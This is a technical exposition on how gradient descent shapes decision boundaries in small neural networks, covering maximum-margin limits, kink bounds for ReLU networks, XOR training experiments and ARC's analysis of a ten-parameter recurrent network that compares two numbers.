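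Validation loss, the usual signal for stopping training, can also mislead, because it can rise even if the boundary improves. When the limiting rule gets a validation example wrong, that example's logit keeps growing on the wrong side, which raises the loss. Soudry and colleagues saw this in 2017 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. They recommend watching the validation error.

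For linear units with an exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues improved the convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t by increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks.

### Class imbalance, weight decay and wrong labels

Copies of an example add no new constraints, so class imbalance alone does not change the maximum-margin limit. It does change the route. Suppose there is one positive example at 1 and 100 copies of a negative example at −1. The limiting threshold is 0. Late in training, the pulls on the bias balance when

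e^(−(w + b)) = 100 e^(−(w − b)),

which gives b = −½ ln 100, or about −2.3. The threshold is then 2.3/w, displaced towards the rare class, and it returns to 0 only as fast as w grows. With the loss summed over the examples, the threshold is at about 0.19 at time 10,000 and 0.14 at time 1,000,000.

Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues that the best penalised solution approaches the maximum-margin solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. With a penalty of fixed size, the solution is generally different.

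The displacement is easy to calculate if the penalty applies to w but not to b. The gradient of the loss with respect to b is the average of output minus label, so when training converges, the average output must equal the share of positive labels. The table shows the result for a very large number of uniform inputs on [0, 1], with a cut-off at 0.9 and the penalty holding w at a given value.

| Weight | Learned threshold | Average error |
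|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.946 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 0.907 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.9001 | 0.01% |

With a weight of 5, the threshold lies outside the interval, so the unit outputs no for every input. With a cut-off at 0.5, the two classes are the same size, and by symmetry the threshold is exactly 0.5 for every weight. In this setting, class imbalance and a small weight together cause errors that neither causes alone.

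Wrong labels have a similar effect because they increase the loss at large weights. If a few labels are flipped at random, no threshold fits all the examples, so the loss is lowest at finite weights. With the cut-off at 0.9 again, 10 per cent of the labels flipped and no penalty, the best weight is only about 3.4 and the threshold is about 1.03. The unit therefore outputs no everywhere again, although 90 per cent of the labels above 0.9 are yes. With the cut-off at 0.5, the same noise does not move the threshold. A network with hidden units is less constrained, but it may fit individual wrong labels by adding extra switches between yes and no.

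### Networks with a hidden layer

Adding a hidden layer changes the margin problem because the logit is no longer linear in the weights. The main theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the logit by c^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no output bias is homogeneous with L = 2. The normalised margin is the smallest logit in the training set, signed so that correct classifications are positive, divided by the L-th power of the length of the parameter vector.

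*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) assumes that training at some point brings the loss so low that every example must be classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction that the parameters approach is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the margin problem, so it passes the standard first-order test for a constrained optimum. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction converges. For ReLU networks, these results apply to gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

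Passing the first-order test guarantees an optimum for a single linear unit, because the problem is convex and has one solution, but not for a network with a hidden layer. Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) studied networks with one input number and rules with any number of switches in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*. They stress that the KKT point may not even be a local optimum. They also point out that trained hidden biases count towards the length of the parameter vector, as b² does in the example with inputs −1 and 9.

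The margin also grows slowly in convolutional networks. In 2019, Lyu and Li trained such networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012.

### Data labelled by a linear rule

A network with a hidden layer can learn a bent boundary even when the intended boundary is straight. Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) studied when this happens in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*. Their networks have one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, units that output z when z is positive and αz otherwise, for some α between 0 and 1. Half the outgoing weights equal a fixed v and half equal −v, and training changes only the incoming weights. A linear rule labels the data, and every point lies at least some fixed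 distance from the rule's boundary.

They first proved that stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time, reaches any desired training loss for every network size and every scale of starting weights. This means the network fits the training data, but it doesn't determine the shape of the boundary.

The shape of the decision boundary depends on whether the units' incoming weight vectors cluster. Suppose all units with a positive outgoing weight have incoming weight vectors within a distance r of their average, and likewise for the units with a negative outgoing weight. Then the network agrees with the linear rule given by the difference of the two averages, except possibly in a wedge around that rule's boundary. If r is 1 per cent of the distance between the averages, the wedge extends about 1.1 degrees to either side. If r is zero, the boundary is exactly straight,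 although the logit need not be linear.

Sarussi and colleagues also gave a condition under which gradient flow ends in perfect clusters. Once the loss is low, all units whose outgoing weights have the same sign must have weighted sums of the same sign on each training example, and these sums must stay at least a fixed margin from zero. The theorem assumes this condition and does not derive it from the starting weights or the data.

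Their experiments indicate that the scale of the starting weights determines the shape of the learned boundary. A network with 100 hidden units, trained on points in the plane, learned a straight boundary when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001 and a curved one when it was 30. On pairs of MNIST digits such as 3 and 5, the share of training and test images in the wedge fell to zero with small starting weights but not with large ones.

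In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) removed the assumption of agreement for symmetric data, where every example x is matched by an example −x with the opposite label. They proved that, on such data, gradient flow takes leaky ReLU networks with small starting weights to the linear rule with the largest margin. Symmetry helps because two leaky ReLUs with opposite incoming and outgoing weights add up to a linear function. For any z, the output at z minus the output at −z is (1 + α)z, where α is the slope for negative inputs. On symmetric data, replacing every unit with such a pair does not reduce the normalised margin.

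When the data aren't symmetric, a straight boundary may not have the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues showed that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset can lead gradient flow to a linear rule with a smaller margin than the network could achieve. This is consistent with the KKT theorem.

Sarussi and colleagues compare two hand-built networks, one with leaky ReLUs and one with ordinary ReLUs. In each, two hidden units take x₁ and x₂ respectively as inputs and have outgoing weights 1 and −1. With leaky ReLUs, the logit is positive exactly when x₁ > x₂, because the activation always rises with its input. With ordinary ReLUs, the logit is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), which is zero whenever neither input is positive. If zero counts as yes, the boundary follows the diagonal down to the origin and then turns along the negative x₁ axis. When the intended rule is x₁ > x₂ and the inputs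 are independent standard normals, both inputs are negative a quarter of the time. The network answers yes in all of those cases and is wrong in half of them, so its average error is 12.5 per cent.

This example proves that clustering does not guarantee a straight boundary for ReLUs, but its weights were not trained. A ReLU network can also have a straight boundary, as the two-ReLU network in the forward-pass example does. Lyu and colleagues report a theorem about training from Phuong and Lampert (2021). It applies to data in which every example, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, could itself serve as a weight vector that separates the classes. On such data, ReLU networks of any width that start with small weights converge to a piecewise linear function that maximises the margin.

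### Small ReLU classifiers solved exactly

Most of these theorems describe gradient flow, or start only after the network fits the data. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, found a case small enough to follow with ordinary steps, including large ones. The examples are −1, 0 and 1, with labels yes, no and yes. They fit a threshold on the size of x, which is the length rule in one dimension. The network has two ReLUs and three trained numbers:

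logit = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g.

Every setting that classifies the three examples correctly satisfies |w| > |b|. If training stays in this region with a constant learning rate η, the logit after t steps approaches

(2|x| − 1) ln(ηt) + (1 − |x|) ln 3

for every x between −1 and 1. The first term grows without limit, so the boundary tends to |x| = 1/2, halfway between the classes. The second term does not grow, and its effect fades only logarithmically. Setting the expression to zero gives the boundary of a stopped run: |x| ≈ 0.43 when ηt is 100, 0.47 when it is 10,000 and 0.48 when it is 1,000,000. If the intended rule is |x| ≥ 1/2, a stopped run says yes too often. The same three labels also fit the rule |x| ≥ 0.8, and training would still head for 1/2.

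The learning rate affects how fast training converges and whether it succeeds, but not the limit it reaches. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training stays in the good region if, for example, η is at most half the starting size of w. Letting the learning rate grow in proportion to |w|, with a factor of at most 1/4, leads to the same boundary and lowers the loss faster. But a step that is too large can push b below −|w|, in which case both hidden units become dead neurons and training fails.

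The result relies on the two units having opposite incoming weights. When the weights can vary independently, the authors prove convergence only from starting points near the limiting direction. Even gradient flow can leave the good region from some other starting points. The authors also trained networks with 16 hidden units to tell the MNIST digits 3 and 5 apart. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the data and seven ended with every hidden unit inactive.

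Changing the loss changes where training ends, even for such small networks. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models with one or two ReLUs that predict numbers under a squared loss. A squared loss can reach zero at finite weights, so the weights do not grow forever. When the inputs are random and their dimension is high enough, gradient descent ends close to, but not exactly at, the shortest weights that fit the data.

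## Rules that switch more than once

As x grows, the rule x ≥ 3 changes its answer once, and the interval rule 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 changes it twice. Other rules on one number switch r times, for any whole number r. A trained network can misplace any of these switches, and it can also learn too few or too many.

A wide network can represent rules with many unwanted switches. With one input and 1,000 hidden ReLUs, the logit can have 1,000 kinks (points where its slope changes) and can cross zero about as often. Extra crossings between training examples would not raise the loss. Nevertheless, Safran and colleagues proved in 2022 that training can lead to a logit whose number of kinks depends on r and not on the network's width.

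### Counting the kinks of a trained network

The theorem concerns a network with one input, one hidden layer of k ReLUs and no output bias, trained by gradient flow. The labels are the sign of a second network of the same kind with only r ReLUs. That sign switches at most r times, and r ReLUs are enough to produce any rule with up to r switches. The inputs are drawn from a distribution on [−R, R] with bounded density.

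In the first stage, training fits the examples. The theorem requires a network wide enough that, at the start, every stretch of inputs with a constant answer very probably contains at least three kinks, and at least four other units are active on all the data. Changing a few output weights can then improve the logit of any badly fitted example without worsening the others. The loss therefore keeps falling until its average over the n examples is at most 1/(2n), which makes the total loss at most 1/2. A single wrong answer would add at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so every training answer is correct.

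From then on, the result of Lyu and Li on maximum margins applies, and the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point. At such a point, each unit's incoming weight w and bias b satisfy

w = v Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and b = v Σ λᵢyᵢ.

Here v is the unit's outgoing weight, yᵢ is the label (−1 or +1), and λᵢ is a non-negative number that is zero except for support examples, those with the smallest margin. The sums run over the examples on which the unit is active. The kink lies at −b/w, so v cancels, and any two units that are active on the same support examples have their kinks in the same place. Between two neighbouring support examples, all units that are active to the right of their kink therefore share one kink position, and all units that are active to the left share another, so there can be at most two kinks there, however many units the network has.

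This does not yet limit the total, because there may be many support examples. Safran and colleagues next consider a run of examples on one side of zero that share a label, such as yes. After rescaling, the logit is 1 at every support example in the run. The equations above allow at most two kinks in the run at which the slope decreases. The logit can rise above 1 and return only if its slope decreases in between, so it does this in at most two of the gaps between support examples. By a similar argument, it dips below 1 in at most five gaps, and it is flat in all the others.

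That leaves at most 30 kinks in each run. There are at most r + 1 runs, and one of them may have to be split at zero. Adding up to two kinks in each of the r + 3 spaces around the runs gives

30(r + 2) + 2(r + 3) = 32r + 66 kinks,

or 32r + 67 linear regions.

A rule with so few regions cannot fit many examples by accident, which gives an error bound. The average error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

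C₀(r ln(1/ε) + ln(2/δ))/ε,

where C₀ is a constant whose value the theorem does not specify. The width k does not appear in this formula. For comparison, suppose that every switch ended up midway between its two neighbouring examples. With n uniform inputs on [0, 1] and well-separated switches, the average error would be about r/(2n), by the calculation for a single threshold. The theorem guarantees nearly the same dependence on r and n, up to a logarithm and the unknown constant.

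### What the theorem leaves open

For a single cut-off, r is 1 and the bound allows 99 linear regions, although one is enough. For an interval, it allows 131. Safran and colleagues note that they could lower the constants but preferred a simpler proof. A logit with 99 regions could switch dozens of times. The error bound ensures only that the network is wrong on a small share of inputs from the training distribution. It does not rule out an error on any particular input, and it does not apply to inputs from outside that distribution.

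The theorem also requires starting weights far from those used in ordinary practice. For a cut-off at 0, uniform inputs on [−1, 1], 100 examples and a failure probability of at most 10 per cent, it requires about 38,000 hidden units. The starting weights must have a standard deviation of at least 8 × 10¹⁰ in the hidden layer and at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the output layer. Hidden weights usually start with a standard deviation of around 1 or less. The proof requires large hidden weights because a given change in a large weight moves the kink less, so the kinks stay near their starting positions until the network fits the data.

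Only the first stage needs these particular starting weights. The limit of 32r + 67 regions holds for any starting weights from which gradient flow reaches a low enough training loss, but the theorem does not show that gradient flow reaches such a loss from ordinary starting weights.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee the largest margin. In an example from the same paper, a network with two hidden units has to output yes at −4 and at 4. One unit starts with w = 0 and b = v = 1, and the other starts with all its parameters at zero. The second unit never becomes active, and training keeps the parameter vector in its initial direction, which gives a constant logit. The initial vector has a squared length of 2 and gives a logit of 1 at both examples. The logit |x|/4 also equals 1 at both examples, but two units can produce it with a squared length of 1.

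### A network of just the right size

A network with r hidden units can represent any rule with r switches, but it may fail to learn one. Safran and colleagues proved this for a rule that divides [−1, 1] into r + 1 equal stretches with alternating answers, using inputs spread uniformly over the interval.

If a unit's weight and bias start as independent normal numbers with the same standard deviation, its kink falls outside [−1, 1] half the time. In half of those cases, the unit is inactive for all the data. On average, a quarter of the units are therefore dead neurons from the start and stay inactive throughout training.

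Suppose the rule has 20 switches and the network has 20 hidden units. The probability that at least five units are dormant from the start is about 0.59. If so, the others can produce at most 15 switches, and the network will be wrong on at least 12 per cent of inputs, however many examples it is trained on.

The general theorem covers networks with up to αr units. With probability at least 0.25 over the starting weights, the expected exponential loss on new inputs never falls below (1 − 0.75α)/4. This bound is 1/16 for a network with r units and 1/160 for one with 1.3r. Reliable learning with starting weights drawn this way therefore requires at least about 1.3r units.

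The requirement depends on how the weights are initialized. Concentrating the inputs on a smaller interval can raise it towards 2r, because more kinks then start outside the data. If all the biases start at zero, as is common, every kink starts at the origin, so no units are dormant for this reason.

### Fits with the smallest weights

Another approach is to ignore the training process and find the functions that fit the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. In 2019, *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* identified these functions for networks with one input and one hidden layer, leaving biases out of the sum. If the network must reproduce given output values exactly, joining the data points with straight lines is always one of the solutions with the smallest sum.

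This solution is usually not unique, because the cost normally depends only on the total change in slope. That total is 3 whether the slope falls from 2 to −1 at one kink, at two kinks or gradually. In the 2019 paper, networks of 20 and 100 units trained on the same ten points both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions.

Suppose that, in the examples, a rule with three switches labels −4 as no, −3 and −1 as yes, 1 and 3 as no, and 4 as yes. Let the logit be −1 at each no and 1 at each yes. One solution joins the points with straight lines, so it is flat between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3. Another extends the sloping lines until they meet, which replaces the first flat piece with a peak and the second with a trough.

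| Fit | Positions of kinks | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between points | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 6 | 15.5 |
| One kink per run | −7/3, 7/3 | 6 | 15.2 |

Both logits cross zero at −3.5, 0 and 3.5, so they give the same yes-or-no answer for every input. The extra freedom affects only the network's confidence within a run of equal labels.

The last column counts hidden biases as well as weights, which multiplies the penalty for a kink at position p by √(1 + p²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, derived this factor for networks with a skip connection, a direct linear path from input to output whose weights are not penalised. They proved that it makes the exact fit with the smallest penalty unique for given output values. Changing the penalty on the weights can also remove the ambiguity.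 *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that raising each unit's contribution to a small enough power before summing favours the fewest kinks. With a power of 1/2, a single change of slope by 3 has a penalty of √3, or about 1.7, whereas changes by 2 and 1 have a total penalty of about 2.4.

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) identifies all the best solutions for yes-or-no labels that switch r times, where r is at least three. In each solution, a straight line joins the two examples on either side of each switch, so the boundary is at their midpoint. If the norm being minimized includes biases, the best solution is unique and has exactly r linear regions, provided that the first two runs of equal labels lie to the left of zero and the last two to the right. With three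 switches, that is three regions, compared with the 163 that the 2022 bound allows.

The margin problem for gradient flow also includes biases in its objective, but gradient flow may end at a KKT point that is not optimal. Drabik and colleagues constructed such points for four examples at −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels. When the objective excludes biases, its minimum for these examples is 6, but KKT points also exist with values of 7 and 11. Drabik and colleagues constructed a similar case in which the objective includes biases. Adding a skip connection makes every KKT point optimal.

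Their experiments fit this result. They trained networks with a small weight penalty from 60 random starts per setting, using Adam. Networks with the skip connection reached or nearly reached the minimum loss. Without the connection, the best runs reached the minimum, but the average loss usually stayed well above it. It is still unknown whether gradient flow without a penalty tends to find the solution with r regions.

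### XOR as a rule with two switches

The output of XOR, or "exactly one of two", switches twice as the sum of its inputs goes from 0 to 2. Two hidden units are just enough to represent XOR, so training a network of that size tests whether it can learn both switches with no spare units. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) reports that sigmoid units are more robust than ReLUs on this task and need much less tuning of settings such as the learning rate.

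Even with sigmoid units, training often fails. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden sigmoid units 100 times, each from random starting weights, and it rarely answered all four cases correctly. When they grouped the runs by how similar the final weights were, only one cluster got all four cases right. Another cluster, apparently a large one, got three right, and some other runs got only two.

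All networks in the successful cluster used approximately the same gates. One hidden unit computed NAND, which is true when the inputs sum to 0 or 1, and the other computed NOR, which is true only when they sum to 0. The output has to be yes when NAND is true and NOR is false, which happens only for a sum of 1. The researchers described the output unit as an implication gate, but strictly, XOR requires the negation of the implication "if NAND, then NOR".

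In the 75 per cent cluster, all three units computed NOR. If both hidden units compute NOR of the inputs, the output unit's NOR inverts their shared output, so the network computes OR. OR is correct except when both inputs are true. These networks had learned the first switch, between sums of 0 and 1, but not the second.

The two hidden units are interchangeable, so successful runs should also have produced a cluster with NAND and NOR swapped. The researchers attributed the absence of this cluster to the small number of runs. However, ten independent successes would all have NAND and NOR in the same order only about once in 512 times. Either there were very few successes or the starting weights differed systematically between the two units.

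Success rates vary widely between experiments. cybertronai's *XOR* repeats a 1986 experiment by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, with two hidden sigmoid units and a squared-error loss. Training succeeded from 25 of 30 random starts, after a median of 730 passes through the four cases. The other five runs stalled at about 50 per cent accuracy. The 1986 paper reported about 558 passes and only about two failures in hundreds of runs, but the researchers nudged the weights of stuck runs and continued training.

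The successful networks in the repeat typically learned the same solution as the hand-built network, OR minus AND. In one run, all outputs stayed near 0.5 for about 1,000 passes, then accuracy jumped to 100 per cent once the hidden units had become useful. A variant with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output succeeded in 29 of 30 runs but took longer.

A spare hidden unit also helps. In the experiment with 100 runs, a network with three hidden units learned XOR at the first attempt. The researchers then trained this larger network 20 times, and in about 70 per cent of cases they could delete one hidden unit without changing any answer. In another case, two units computed the same function and each supplied half of the signal to the output. Deleting one stopped the network from computing XOR correctly, and doubling the other's outgoing weight fixed this.

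*The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) found that, in networks trained with a weight penalty and more than two hidden units, the two-unit solution was always a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in one direction for every spare unit. The smallest networks that training produced used three units. This is compatible with the results above, because a third unit can lower the loss by making correct answers more confident, and deleting it then leaves the answers unchanged.

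When training fails on an interval rule, the network can learn a rule with neither switch. In the yes-no-yes problem that Nguyen and colleagues solved, only the output bias can still change once both hidden units are dead. The best constant logit is ln 2, which makes the network answer yes everywhere. Two of the three answers are then correct, and the total loss is ln(27/4), or about 1.91.

### Repeated training on a step-like function

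Larger networks are harder to describe in terms of gates. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram trained ReLU networks with about 100 parameters on a function that jumps between 0 and 1. They matched the function almost exactly, and smaller networks did noticeably worse. Each training run gave different weights and a different learning curve, with the loss falling in sudden drops as the network became able to represent more of the function.

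Related working notes from 2026, *What generic regularities exist in trained vs. untrained networks?*, specify a set-up of this kind. The function is 1 when −2 ≤ x < −1 or 0 ≤ x < 2, and 0 otherwise, so it switches four times. The training data are 5,000 random inputs between −3 and 3. The network has three hidden layers of eight ReLUs, with 169 parameters, and the code trains it from five random starts for up to 15,000 passes.

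A smaller network with a single hidden layer of eight ReLUs, two per jump, is enough for this task. It has 25 parameters, although some of them would have to be large. The notes also propose that the distribution of weights generally broadens during training. This would be expected for a function with sharp jumps, but the notes leave open how the result changes with the function.

Networks with different weights can perform the same computation. The eight units in a layer can appear in 40,320 orders, so reordering all three layers gives about 6.6 × 10¹³ weight settings that compute exactly the same function. Rescaling the ReLUs gives infinitely many more. Wolfram does not distinguish these trivial differences from real differences in method.

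Wolfram also tried a system without adjustable weights, a grid in which each cell follows one of two simple logic rules. Each training step changed the rule in one randomly chosen cell and kept the change unless it increased the error. After 50,000 attempted changes, one grid came close to the intended function. Different sequences of changes produced different grids, and nearly all computed the function accurately.

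From such cases, Wolfram concludes that training usually finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, with no identifiable mechanism. The XOR networks are a counterexample at the smallest scale, because researchers could identify the gates in both the successful and the failed runs. For a network with 100 or more parameters, being hard to interpret is also only weak evidence that it contains no mechanism. In the networks that Safran and colleagues studied, thousands of units with different weights can share a few kinks, so the learned function can be much simpler than the weights suggest.

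## A ten-parameter network that compares two numbers

Researchers could name the gates in a trained XOR network partly because it has only four possible inputs. A network that compares two real numbers has infinitely many, but if it is small enough, researchers can still read the whole learned rule from its weights. ARC released such a network in January 2026 as part of AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, grouped into four families by task.

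ARC's researchers spent the longest time studying a family of networks whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the network just has to compare them, and the intended boundary is the line x₁ = x₂.

### Reading two numbers in turn

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time, using the same weights at each step, and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. The state h starts at zero. For each number x, the network computes

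new h = ReLU(W_rec · old h + W_in · x),

and after the last number it computes the logits W_out · h. There is one logit for each position in the sequence, and the network's answer is the position with the largest logit. With two hidden units and two numbers, W_in has two weights, W_rec has four and W_out has four, which makes ten. There are no biases.

ARC simplified the weights by rescaling the ReLUs, which does not change the network's function. Suppose the input weights were 0.5 and −2. Doubling the first unit's scale and halving the second's turns them into 1 and −1. Each unit's weight to itself stays the same, the weight from the second unit to the first becomes four times larger, and the output weights change to compensate.

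After rescaling, the first step is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁).

The network needs both units to remember x₁, because a single ReLU would lose either the positive or the negative values. The second step compares the stored number with x₂:

k₁ = ReLU(x₂ − a·h₁ + b·h₂), k₂ = ReLU(−x₂ + c·h₁ − d·h₂).

In the trained network, a and d are positive and at most 1, while b and c are at least 1. The first logit rises with k₁ and falls with k₂, and the second logit does the opposite. The second logit minus the first is therefore

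D = Q·k₂ − P·k₁,

where P and Q are positive numbers that depend on the output weights. If D is positive, the network's answer is that the second number is smaller.

### Six regions, two with errors

Since there are no biases, multiplying both inputs by a positive number multiplies D by the same number. The boundaries between linear regions are therefore rays from the origin. Substituting the first step into the second gives six regions:

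| Region | Active units | D |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0 and x₂ < ax₁ | k₂ | Q(cx₁ − x₂), always positive |
| x₁ > 0 and ax₁ < x₂ < cx₁ | both | (Pa + Qc)x₁ − (P + Q)x₂ |
| x₁ > 0 and x₂ > cx₁ | k₁ | −P(x₂ − ax₁), always negative |
| x₁ < 0 and x₂ > dx₁ | k₁ | −P(x₂ − bx₁), always negative |
| x₁ < 0 and bx₁ < x₂ < dx₁ | both | (Pb + Qd)x₁ − (P + Q)x₂ |
| x₁ < 0 and x₂ < bx₁ | k₂ | Q(dx₁ − x₂), always positive |

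The network can make errors only in the two regions where both units are active. Each of the other four regions lies entirely on one side of the line x₁ = x₂, and D has the correct sign throughout. For example, in the first region x₂ is less than ax₁, and a is at most 1, so x₂ is the smaller number and D should be positive.

The two regions with both units active contain the line x₁ = x₂. In these regions, the answer switches where x₂ = mx₁, with m = (Pa + Qc)/(P + Q) for positive x₁ and m = (Pb + Qd)/(P + Q) for negative x₁. Each m is a weighted average of two numbers, one at most 1 and the other at least 1. The network is exact if both averages equal 1. In the trained network, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in these regions match to about 1 part in 2,048.

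This is enough to calculate the error rate. Near a slope of 1, changing the slope by 1/2,048 turns a line by about half that amount, or 0.00024 radians. The learned boundary is off by about this angle on each side of the origin, so the network is wrong over a total angle of about 1/2,048 radians out of 2π. ARC measures accuracy on independent standard normal inputs, which are equally likely to point in any direction. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

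The errors in the forward-pass example fell in a strip of constant width, but in the AlgZoo network, the difference between the two numbers that can cause an error grows with the numbers themselves. The network can be wrong about numbers near 1 only when they differ by less than about 0.0005, and about numbers near 1,000 only when they differ by less than about 0.5.

The error rate therefore depends on the input distribution. If both numbers are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 1, the network gives the wrong answer when their difference has a particular sign and is smaller than about 0.05 in magnitude. This happens about 1.4 per cent of the time, roughly 180 times the rate for standard normal inputs.

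### An exact network built by hand

The analysis also shows how to write a network that makes no errors. ARC sets a, b, c and d to 1 and gives every output weight a size of 1:

| Weights | Learned, after rescaling | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden units | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Recurrent, into first unit | from −1 to 0; at least 1 | −1, 1 |
| Recurrent, into second unit | at least 1; from −1 to 0 | 1, −1 |
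| Into first logit | positive, negative | 1, −1 |
| Into second logit | negative, positive | −1, 1 |

For the input (2, 1), the state after the first number is (2, 0). The recurrent weights turn this into (−2, 2), and the second number adds (1, −1). The sum is (−1, 1), and the ReLUs change it to (0, 1). The logits are −1 and 1, so the network correctly picks the second position. The table shows the same calculation for (1, 2) and for a pair of negative numbers.

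| Input | State after first number | State after second number | Logits | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | −1, 1 | second |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −1 | first |
| (−1, −3) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | −2, 2 | second |

The final state is always (ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₁ − x₂)). These are the same two hidden values as in the forward-pass example, and D is exactly 2(x₁ − x₂). The two error-prone regions are gone because now ax₁ = cx₁ and bx₁ = dx₁.

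A network can also be exact without having these weights. The two averages equal 1 whenever

P(1 − a) = Q(c − 1) and P(b − 1) = Q(1 − d).

In the hand-built network, both sides of each equation are zero. The equations also hold if, for example, a = d = 0.5, b = c = 1.5 and P = Q. Eight weights can vary after rescaling, and two equations constrain them, so the exact networks form a six-dimensional family. The trained network is very close to this family but not in it. If c in the example were 1.501 instead of 1.5, the boundary for positive x₁ would have a slope of 1.0005 instead of 1, an error about as large as the trained network's.

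An AI model can now write exact recurrent networks. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes tests in which the model Astra wrote the weights of recurrent ReLU networks. Each network had to reproduce a given state machine, a rule that reads a word of bits and accepts or rejects it. The smallest task had a machine with 5 states and a network with 31 units. All 25 scored networks were correct to within 10⁻⁷ on every possible input word. Astra started with the rule and wrote the weights, whereas explaining a trained network means starting with the weights and finding the rule.

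### Estimating accuracy without sampling

People usually measure a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the mistakes. A mechanistic estimate is instead deduced from the weights. It can be very crude, as in ARC's example of estimating 10 per cent accuracy for a network that chooses among ten positions, without looking at the weights. ARC holds that an explanation of a trained network's performance amounts to a mechanistic estimate, and that the quality of the estimate measures the quality of the explanation.

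The term "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives examples of what it rules out. One may never assume that a network's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs, or that two units inside the network are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes what an estimator may do with such samples. Suppose its analysis of the weights predicts an average output of one half, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs it tries. It may count those 100 outputs as known, but it must keep its estimate of one half for all other inputs until it finds a structural reason to change it.

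Knowledge of structure can more than offset the disadvantage that this restriction seems to impose on mechanistic estimates. In an example from the same post, an output occurs only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to detect the output. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply the three.

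ARC therefore compares the squared error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling at equal compute. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for every architecture, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with any amount of compute, given a short explanation of the particular weights. That explanation could simply contain the answer, so the version that Neyman and colleagues endorse requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network.

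The ten-parameter network passes this test easily. Measuring the error rate to within 10 per cent by sampling would take over a million pairs, while the mechanistic estimate takes a few operations. ARC could also have made the estimate exact, up to rounding, by calculating the coefficients in the two error-prone regions instead of checking only that they match to 1 part in 2¹¹.

### Counting surprise

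The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced its other test, surprise accounting, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The test adds the surprise in the explanation itself, such as the number of checks that happened to come out right, to the surprise that remains in the network's performance once the explanation is known. It counts surprise in bits, and an event with probability 1/2ᵏ has k bits.

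The post illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs. This explanation takes 1 bit to state and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits.

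The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of the two is always true. Confirming this takes 23 yes-or-no checks of the gates and leaves nothing surprising, so the total falls to 23 bits.

For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
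- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions without errors
- 22 bits for the two matches to 1 part in 2¹¹, at 11 bits each

The formulas for the six regions suggest a slightly lower total. In the first region, for example, the coefficients are Qc and Q, so Qc is larger whenever c is larger than 1. The same holds in the other three regions without errors. The four comparisons therefore repeat the four checks on the sizes of the recurrent weights, and counting each pair once gives 36 bits.

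An explanation is complete by this measure if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC considers this plausible here, since training probably had to tune the coefficients to make them match, but it does not measure the bits of optimisation. Storing the weights takes 320 bits (ten weights of 32 bits each), which gives a loose upper limit.

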